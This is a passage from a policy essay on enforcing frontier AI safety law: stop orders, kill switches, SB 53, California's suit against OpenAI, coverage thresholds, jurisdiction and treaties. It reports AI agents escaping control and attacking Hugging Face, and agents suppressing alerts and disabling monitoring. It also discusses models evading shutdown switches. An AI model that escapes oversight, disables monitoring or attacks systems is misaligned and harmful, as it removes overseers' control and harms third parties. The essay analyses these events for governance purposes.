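A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day in an emergency, and an order from Homeland Security might take only hours, but even that may be too slow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, less than the 72 hours that Anthropic's draft would give an evaluator to report an imminent danger. Nobody connected the attack with OpenAI while it was under way, so no official could have ordered the company to stop it. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only a week after the attack ended.

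Stop orders are better suited to dangers that build up slowly. Officials could forbid the release of a model that had helped testers design a pathogen, or halt a training programme after a series of escapes. For fast incidents, the more useful provision of the AI Kill Switch Act requires developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. A developer could then program the shutdown to start automatically if monitoring detects an agent outside its permitted network.

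But the monitoring has to work. According to an allegation reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A legal duty to install a shutdown switch would therefore achieve little unless the law also required the developer to test the switch against a model trying to avoid it.

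### How governments could misuse the power

A government that can shut down a model can threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety. It might do this to punish a company whose chief executive criticised the president, to favour a competitor, or to make a company remove limits on military use. The company would have a strong reason to comply quietly, because even a short shutdown would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

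Politicians can try to use a legitimate regulatory power against their critics. American law let regulators decide who could broadcast, and in 1972 President Nixon told aides that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences because of its reporting on Watergate. Challengers, some with ties to him, then contested the licences of two of the company's stations in Florida. The company kept its licences, but its share price fell sharply during the dispute.

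The AI Kill Switch Act seems more open to this kind of abuse than Anthropic's draft, because a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss would issue the order. Requiring a judge's approval makes abuse harder but delays the order. A reasonable compromise would let officials stop a model immediately for a few days and then require them to justify the order in court. The judge could examine secret evidence in private, and officials could publish their reasons once the danger had passed. A company could still suffer from one improper order, but the government could not keep its model shut down on a pretext.

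Officials may also use the power too rarely. Suppose that stopping a company's models for a week costs it $770 million in revenue, and that there is a one in 1,000 chance the models would otherwise cause a $1 trillion catastrophe that week. The order is worth making because it prevents an expected loss of $1 billion. But in 999 cases out of 1,000 there would have been no catastrophe, so officials would look as if they had wasted $770 million. After a few such cases, they would be under great pressure to wait for firmer evidence, and an indifferent firm would hire lawyers to argue that the earlier orders had been false alarms.

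### The first accusations under SB 53

The first public accusations under California's law came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies. In February 2026, it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI disputed this interpretation of the framework, saying the safeguards were required only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

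The September accusation was simpler. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a framework in May to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers.

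OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach, and said that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. But the older framework does not assess loss of control, so this does not explain the missing assessment that seems most important after July. If a company promises a tier in its framework and publishes reports without one, its case is weak, at least on the wording.

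Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and the Midas Project could do no more than publish its findings. If the state proved a violation for each of the three releases, the maximum fine would be $3 million. Writing the missing assessments would probably cost less than that, so the law might deter even a firm that is indifferent to catastrophic risk. It might not deter such a firm if an assessment would reveal a danger that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to fix.

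### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He sued the company on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls the case the first by any state over the alleged cyberattacks.

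The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks.

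OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. No court has yet decided who is right.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and an 1872 provision on public nuisance. Both are older than SB 53, which the caption does not cite. SB 53 could still matter, because a plaintiff can use a violation of another statute to show that a practice is unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids when those policies are part of a company's published framework.

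California's choice of older laws suggests that a state depends less on its AI statute than the gaps in SB 53 imply. The July attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report, but it may still have been an unfair practice or a nuisance. The older laws also offer stronger remedies. California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests models, and to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Such an order could restrict internal use of models, which no state AI statute now allows officials to stop.

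The size of the fines depends on how the court counts violations. The complaint seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it names two OpenAI organisations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each organisation, the total would be $400,000. But California courts sometimes count each misleading communication separately. In 2020, a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after finding about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeal court later reduced the sum to $302 million. If a court counted OpenAI's statements to its customers this way, the older law could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53.

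However, part of the case depends on what OpenAI promised, and a firm that had promised very little could escape that part. The nuisance claim does not depend on promises, but courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. California cities and counties used it successfully against lead paint makers, who settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids and overturned a $465 million judgment.

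AI developers may release dozens of models in nineteen years. A judge can issue a preliminary order much sooner, but would have to decide before seeing all the evidence, which the state says it has struggled to get. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. If the state is right, a subpoena gives officials less access than a legal right to inspect the company's records on the spot.

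### Other cases

Four nonprofits filed a broader lawsuit four days before California did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks the same San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. As evidence, it cites an attempted attack on a university library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe.

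If the nonprofits won an order halting development, a court would have created something like a stop order without any new statute. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property of their own, and a judge may hesitate to decide the future of an industry under a law used mostly against misleading advertisements. The lawsuit covers five competitors at once, though, so an order would not leave one careful firm at a disadvantage to the other four.

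Other officials have also relied on general powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing for investors disclosed an investigative demand from the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationwide.

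The FTC can investigate a developer in any state, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook's $5 billion penalty, for example, was for allegedly breaking a 2012 order. An AI developer with no such order against it could therefore expect a first violation to result in little more than legal fees and a promise to change its conduct, unless someone else sued.

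## Which developers and countries the law reaches

A fine or a stop order works only on a developer that the law covers. Legislators therefore need a test that identifies the developers capable of causing a catastrophe, and jurisdiction over each of them based on its work or sales in their territory. A firm indifferent to catastrophic risk could escape the law by staying just below the test's threshold or by doing its riskiest work abroad.

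### Computation and revenue

Most frontier AI laws first use training computation to decide which developers they cover. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that computation correlates strongly with ability among models of the same type and that officials can measure it fairly easily. A high threshold also exempts small firms, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could anticipate large runs by tracking chips and electricity, and could roughly predict the resulting model's abilities.

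SB 53 requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a short report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents. Only those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates, must write and follow a safety framework. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opposition to the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

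It is hard to tell which companies the law covers. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI to count three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On that count, the heaviest duties would fall on two companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but states that no current model meets the threshold. Those claims are hard to reconcile, because the law covers a company only if it has trained such a model or begun to.

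It is unclear which developers the law covers because the leading ones rarely publish how much computation they use. A careful firm can assume that the law applies to it, but an indifferent firm would keep the figure secret and assume that it was exempt. California has told its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and to consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

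### Dangerous models below the threshold

V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, was almost certainly below California's threshold of 10^26 training operations, although Willison (2026) described it as "almost on the frontier" in *DeepSeek V4*. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or about 3 × 10^11 here. DeepSeek would therefore have had to train the model on about 340 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, several times more than any developer has disclosed using. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but probably not enough to close the gap.

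Better algorithms will let more developers do the same. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

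Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and compute thresholds don't count this computation. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, worked this way. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Yet it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Ansari illustrates the possible effect with an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers.

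A developer can grow even as its flagship model gets smaller by the law's measure. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Meanwhile, its projected spending on computation for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. One reason, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that a run of 10^27 operations would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it needed them for experiments and for serving customers.

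These gaps affect even the companies that SB 53 covers, because most of its duties apply only to models above the threshold. If hundreds of agents running on a smaller model escaped and killed someone, California would encourage but not require the developer to report the incident.

A legislature could set a lower threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, which brings it under the strictest duties. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust who was covered, but removed that power from the bill. A low threshold combined with a power to add individual models seems the best way to use computation in a law, because officials can respond to a surprising model without new legislation, although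 they still have to learn that it exists.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than individual models. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Research spending is easier to define than training computation. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run, or keep training a model after release. It may also train a small model with a method that a larger model invented. A law based on training computation would have to settle which of this computation counts, and different states might settle it differently. A firm indifferent to catastrophic risk would choose whichever interpretation kept its models below the threshold.

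Some dangers also don't belong to any single model. A spy could steal the algorithm that makes a company's models capable, or an employee could sabotage its monitoring. A company might own a highly skilled agent without knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose safe products can suddenly become risky if the bank is badly run. Drugs are different because a manufacturer usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. American law mostly regulates banks as companies and drugs as products.

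A law could also apply to any model that tests show to be dangerous. This would target the risk most directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it would give developers a reason not to test.

| Test | Example | Who could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10^26 operations in SB 53, 10^25 in the EU | A developer whose small model computes heavily in use |
| Revenue | $500 million in SB 53 | A rich laboratory with nothing to sell |
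| Research spending | $1 billion a year in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | A cheap imitator |
| Measured ability | A law triggered by dangerous test results | A developer that avoids testing |

Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without a product. If such a company trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not require it to have a safety framework, because that requirement applies only to developers above a revenue threshold. A test based on research spending would cover it.

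A spending test suits a period when only rich companies can build dangerous models, but it becomes less useful as their methods spread, because copying a method costs less than discovering it. To deal with this, a Michigan bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computation if its developer had also spent more than $100 million on computation over the previous year. CSIS suggests that the bill's sponsors had DeepSeek's R1 in mind, which reportedly cost only $6 million but followed hundreds of experiments. The bill would still not cover a developer that copied existing methods and spent less than $100 million on computation that year.

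A proposal in Lawfare would bind every frontier developer to the rules of a self-regulatory organisation supervised by a government agency. This might make the rules easier to update, but somebody would still have to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

### Where a developer works and where it sells

A government has the most power over a developer whose offices, staff and computers are in its territory, because it can search the premises, question employees, seize property and jail executives. Most leading developers are American, so the United States has this power over them and Europe mostly does not.

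Europe's main leverage over foreign developers is access to its market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, added privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service within a month. A government can also use its market to influence how companies make products elsewhere. California, for example, bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023.

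The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread through trade. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two versions. The effect is de facto if companies choose to sell their EU-compliant product in other countries too, and de jure if other governments copy the rules.

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" builds on Bradford's work to explain when a de facto effect is likely, meaning that companies follow European rules even where they don't have to. The European market must be large enough that companies won't abandon it, and its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. European officials must be competent enough to write and enforce the rules well. Customers must keep buying even if compliance makes the product somewhat more expensive or worse. It must also cost more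 to maintain two versions of the product than to sell the compliant version everywhere.

The last condition explains which AI safety rules would spread beyond Europe. If a European rule changed how developers trained a model, they would probably sell the compliant model worldwide, because training a second version would be very expensive. A rule about release is easier to confine to Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld new models that could interpret images from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation, and released them elsewhere. This left Europeans with fewer models to use without making people outside Europe safer.

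Before the EU had finished its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that both versions of the effect were likely for parts of it. American states have since adopted broadly similar duties, but CSIS doubts that they copied Europe. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the 10^26 threshold that most state bills use, and many of the same experts, companies and campaigners helped write the rules on both continents.

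### Internal use abroad

A government that controls access to its market has much less leverage over models that a company never sells there. It is unclear whether the AI Act applies at all to a developer's internal use of its own models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, finds several ways it might. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU, and systems used by anyone located there, which could include a foreign developer's European staff. It also covers systems abroad if someone uses their output in the EU, so it might apply if an American company used an unreleased model in California to automate its research and sent the results to engineers in Paris.

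The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes into service. Pistillo argues for reading both exemptions narrowly, so that a company using AI to develop its next product would not qualify, but he concludes that the question is open. Even if European courts agreed with him, a company could avoid some of the ways the Act might apply to it by keeping the model and its output away from its European offices.

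A legislature could instead make safe internal use a condition of selling any product. The US Food and Drug Administration already inspects foreign drug factories and can block imports from a factory that refuses to admit its inspectors. Europe could likewise require any company that sells AI services there to let inspectors into its laboratories in California. This would combine control over market access with the company-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. The American government might object to foreign inspectors in laboratories it considers vital to national security.

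The size of the market also limits how much a government can demand. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $40 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, and loses a month's worldwide revenue for each month its next model is delayed. The company would accept a European rule that caused a two-month delay, which would cost $6.7 billion, to keep its European revenue of $8 billion. It would leave Europe to avoid a three-month delay, which would cost $10 billion. Europe could therefore make the company run more tests but probably could not make it halt for a year. The United States could, because the company would have to move its staff and computers, as well as leave the American market, to escape the rule.

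### Would developers move?

Frontier AI developers would find it harder than online casinos to move abroad to avoid regulation. When American law made online gambling difficult, casinos could operate from Antigua or Gibraltar with a few servers and a small staff. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which take years to build and use far more electricity than most places can spare. A developer could move its money abroad in a day, but it would still need data centres and researchers to train a model. Researchers could move more easily than data centres, but many have families and friends near San Francisco and could join a competitor there instead of emigrating.

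Evidence from manufacturing also suggests that heavy industry does not relocate easily. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Ederington, Levinson and Minier found that the American industries with the highest pollution control costs also tended to be the least mobile, which helped to explain why earlier studies had found that regulation had little effect on trade. AI developers are probably more mobile than cement plants because they deliver their product online, but they depend at least as heavily on scarce equipment.

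An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, suggested that companies might build training data centres in countries with low regulation, such as those in the Middle East. It also mentioned cheap land and energy and fast construction, which would attract developers regardless of safety rules. A company that builds a data centre abroad is still subject to its home country's law. If an American developer trains a model in Abu Dhabi, an American court can still jail its directors, and it needs an American export licence for the most advanced chips.

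Relocation would have to be very common to make strict rules counterproductive. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, or roughly 10% in total, and a strict law cuts that chance to 0.2% for each one that stays. If three move to a country with no rules and their chance doubles to 2%, the total falls to about 7.4%. The law would increase the total risk only if at least five of the ten moved.

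Even if no developer relocated, a strict law could also increase the risk by letting foreign competitors catch up. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a developer has room for more precautions the further ahead it is. American companies can therefore slow down somewhat, but only by as much as their lead over competitors that the law does not bind.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

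The best models seem to lead open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, by months rather than years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that any ability appearing at the frontier was likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, because open-weight models that run on a personal computer were less than a year behind. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of other leading open-weight models. A gap in points can't be converted precisely into months, and a model with a lower score may still be good enough at biology or hacking to be dangerous.

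Chinese developers have kept up while using far less computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Such companies compensate by using their chips more efficiently, which is another reason computation is a poor guide to danger.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no law can recall them. The files for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 865 gigabytes, fit on a single hard drive. A court could order Hugging Face to remove them, which would slow their spread a little, but the order could not reach copies in private hands. Ansari notes that users can also remove an open-weight model's built-in safeguards by retraining it. Regulation is therefore effective only before publication. Regulators can require an American developer such as Meta to test a model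 thoroughly before publishing its weights, but only China's government can require this of DeepSeek.

China has binding rules on AI, but they mainly serve purposes other than preventing catastrophe. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes rules in force since 2023 that require providers of public AI services capable of influencing public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A 2025 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk to test for, mostly concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. Chinese officials have discussed weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control in a separate framework, but it is not binding. Because the 2023 rules concern services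 for the public, they are weak on companies' internal use of AI, as American law is.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also made a voluntary pledge in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed a 2025 update, which mentions the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, went further and published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for stronger precautions and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on development or release. It offers the framework as a model for other developers. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

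China already has an office that reviews models before release, so its government could add tests for catastrophic risk faster than the United States could build a review system from scratch. Whether it will depends on Chinese politics, which American legislators have little influence over.

Voluntary attention has the same gap. If Anthropic withholds a dangerous model, DeepSeek is still free to publish an equally capable one a few months later. A careful firm's own policy can cover more of the firm's work than a statute does, including its laboratories in every country and models below any legal threshold, but it applies only to that firm. A law also binds the firm's domestic competitors, and foreign ones that want to sell in the same market.

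### Governments as developers

Safety laws often exempt the government's own work. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the "lawful activity of the federal government", and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A military project might build a model as dangerous as any company's, in secret and with fewer people free to object. A contractor with both military and civilian customers could move its riskiest experiments into its secret military work.

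A government can regulate its own agencies by other means, such as inspectors general and legislative committees whose members have security clearance. The United States does this with nuclear weapons, which have their own safety rules and reviewers. But a president who wants a model quickly can usually override an internal reviewer more easily than they could override a court. No domestic law binds a foreign government's project.

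### Chips and cloud computing

The United States can reach some foreign developers through the chips they need. Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading AI chips, and American export law applies to those chips even after they leave the country. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* attributes the model's months-long delay partly to DeepSeek's effort to use Chinese chips, which probably led to a failed training run. Other Chinese labs relied on smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad.

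American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November, the department issued an interim rule on the overseas data centres that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips. A week later, it blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

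Export controls can preserve the lead that gives American developers time for precautions, but they do not make Chinese developers more careful. A company short of chips may cut its safety testing first, because testing uses computation that could otherwise go toward improving the product. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and if it succeeds, the United States will lose this leverage.

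Conditions on access could do more for safety than a ban. The law could require an American cloud company to identify its large customers and refuse to train a model for any developer without an adequate safety framework. The company would not need to know a developer's nationality, and it could cut off any developer that broke the rules. Researchers whom Ansari cites describe cloud companies as possible record-keepers and enforcers for this reason. Training runs suit the scheme because they are long and involve few customers. Monitoring everyday use of models would be harder because it involves huge numbers of small requests and raises serious privacy questions. The conditions would not reach a developer with its own data centre.

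### Agreements between states

Only an agreement between governments could bind a state's own projects. After President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The two sides planned a further exchange by November. Neither arrangement imposes duties on developers, but if escaped AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital from an American data centre, officials could use the incident channel to explain what had happened before anyone mistook the attack for an act of war.

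The United States and China have agreed on limits before. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side gave up little, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The two governments might similarly agree to keep models from helping terrorists make pathogens, because both countries would suffer from an attack. An agreement to slow development would be much harder, because each government would fear that the other was cheating.

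Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that verification problems and national self-interest severely limit any attempt to regulate frontier AI worldwide. The history of biological weapons supports him. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade.

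An AI treaty would be easier to verify in one way, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide from satellites. But satellites cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the computers to find out, so each government would have to let its main rival's experts into some of its most valuable laboratories.

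## Whether adequate laws are passed in time

A developer may build a dangerous model while legislators are still negotiating a law or before the law takes effect. Visible incidents, public opinion, support from companies, and officials willing to act all help turn worry about AI into binding law. California passed SB 53 before any major incident. But a single official can block a law, as California's governor did when he vetoed an earlier bill that both houses of the legislature had approved.

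### Accidents and voters

In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent. Congress had been stalled on a bill to strengthen federal drug law since 1933, and it passed a version within a year of the deaths. Waiting for an accident before passing a law is tolerable if the accident kills a hundred people and everyone else benefits from the lesson, but it is a terrible approach if the first accident could kill millions.

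AI has so far produced warnings instead of disasters, and some officials have responded to them. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the administration after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, which had hacking abilities that no earlier model had shown. The attack on Hugging Face in July led to the AI Kill Switch Act within days.

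In mid-September, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He complained that Congress was waiting for documented harm, as it had with social media. He and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker of the House to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

Most Americans want more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a September poll reported by AP, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast". After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll in which 56% of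 voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice.

That exit poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covered AI and data centres together. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, which many people dislike for their noise and effect on electricity bills. A politician could satisfy many of these voters without doing anything about catastrophic risk.

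### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

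Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, regardless of whether their use was risky, so it could miss dangerous small models and give the public a false sense of security. He had a point about small models, as DeepSeek has since shown, but the veto did not lead to a broader law. A group of experts he asked for advice recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

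State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on those recommendations. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. By then it had no audit or shutdown requirement. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

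These compromises got laws passed, and SB 53 gave other states a text to copy. But mandatory audits will start in Illinois two years later than they would have in California under SB 1047, and developers still have no legal duty to be able to shut their models down.

### A one-sentence memo in Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once worked in sales at Google, proposed a similar law in early 2026. His bill, HB 286, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent.

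On 12 February, the White House sent the leader of Utah's Senate a one-sentence memo calling HB 286 "unfixable" and saying that it "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to President Trump asking him to ease the pressure (Mintz, *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). But the state House majority leader set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026).

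The White House memo may have killed a bill that was already in trouble. A Utah campaigner for children's safety told Axios, in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), that the memo had created enough confusion "to doom" the bill. But KUER (2026), a local radio station, reported that the bill had been stalled since the beginning of February, before the White House wrote the memo.

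Fiefia's voters did not seem to mind his disagreement with the White House. In June he won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to reintroduce the bill. Many things affect local primaries, so the result is only weak evidence of voters' views on AI, but the disagreement did not stop him from winning.

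### Who gets to make the rules

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal floor leaves stricter state laws in force, while a ceiling displaces them too. Congress has argued about pre-emption for longer than about any particular safety duty. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a later attempt through the annual defence bill also failed.

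President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. A president cannot repeal state laws, but he can make them expensive to defend. Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, which mainly addressed discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since he had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

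Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the first serious federal proposal on catastrophic risk in June 2026, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft appeared soon after Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which was probably no coincidence, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and the part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. The table shows how much the proposed restrictions on states have narrowed.

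| Proposal | What states could not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Regulate AI in most ways | 10 years |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Regulate how developers build AI models | 3 years, unless Congress renewed it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | No end date in the official summary |
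| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Rely on rules weaker than the federal ones | No end date announced |

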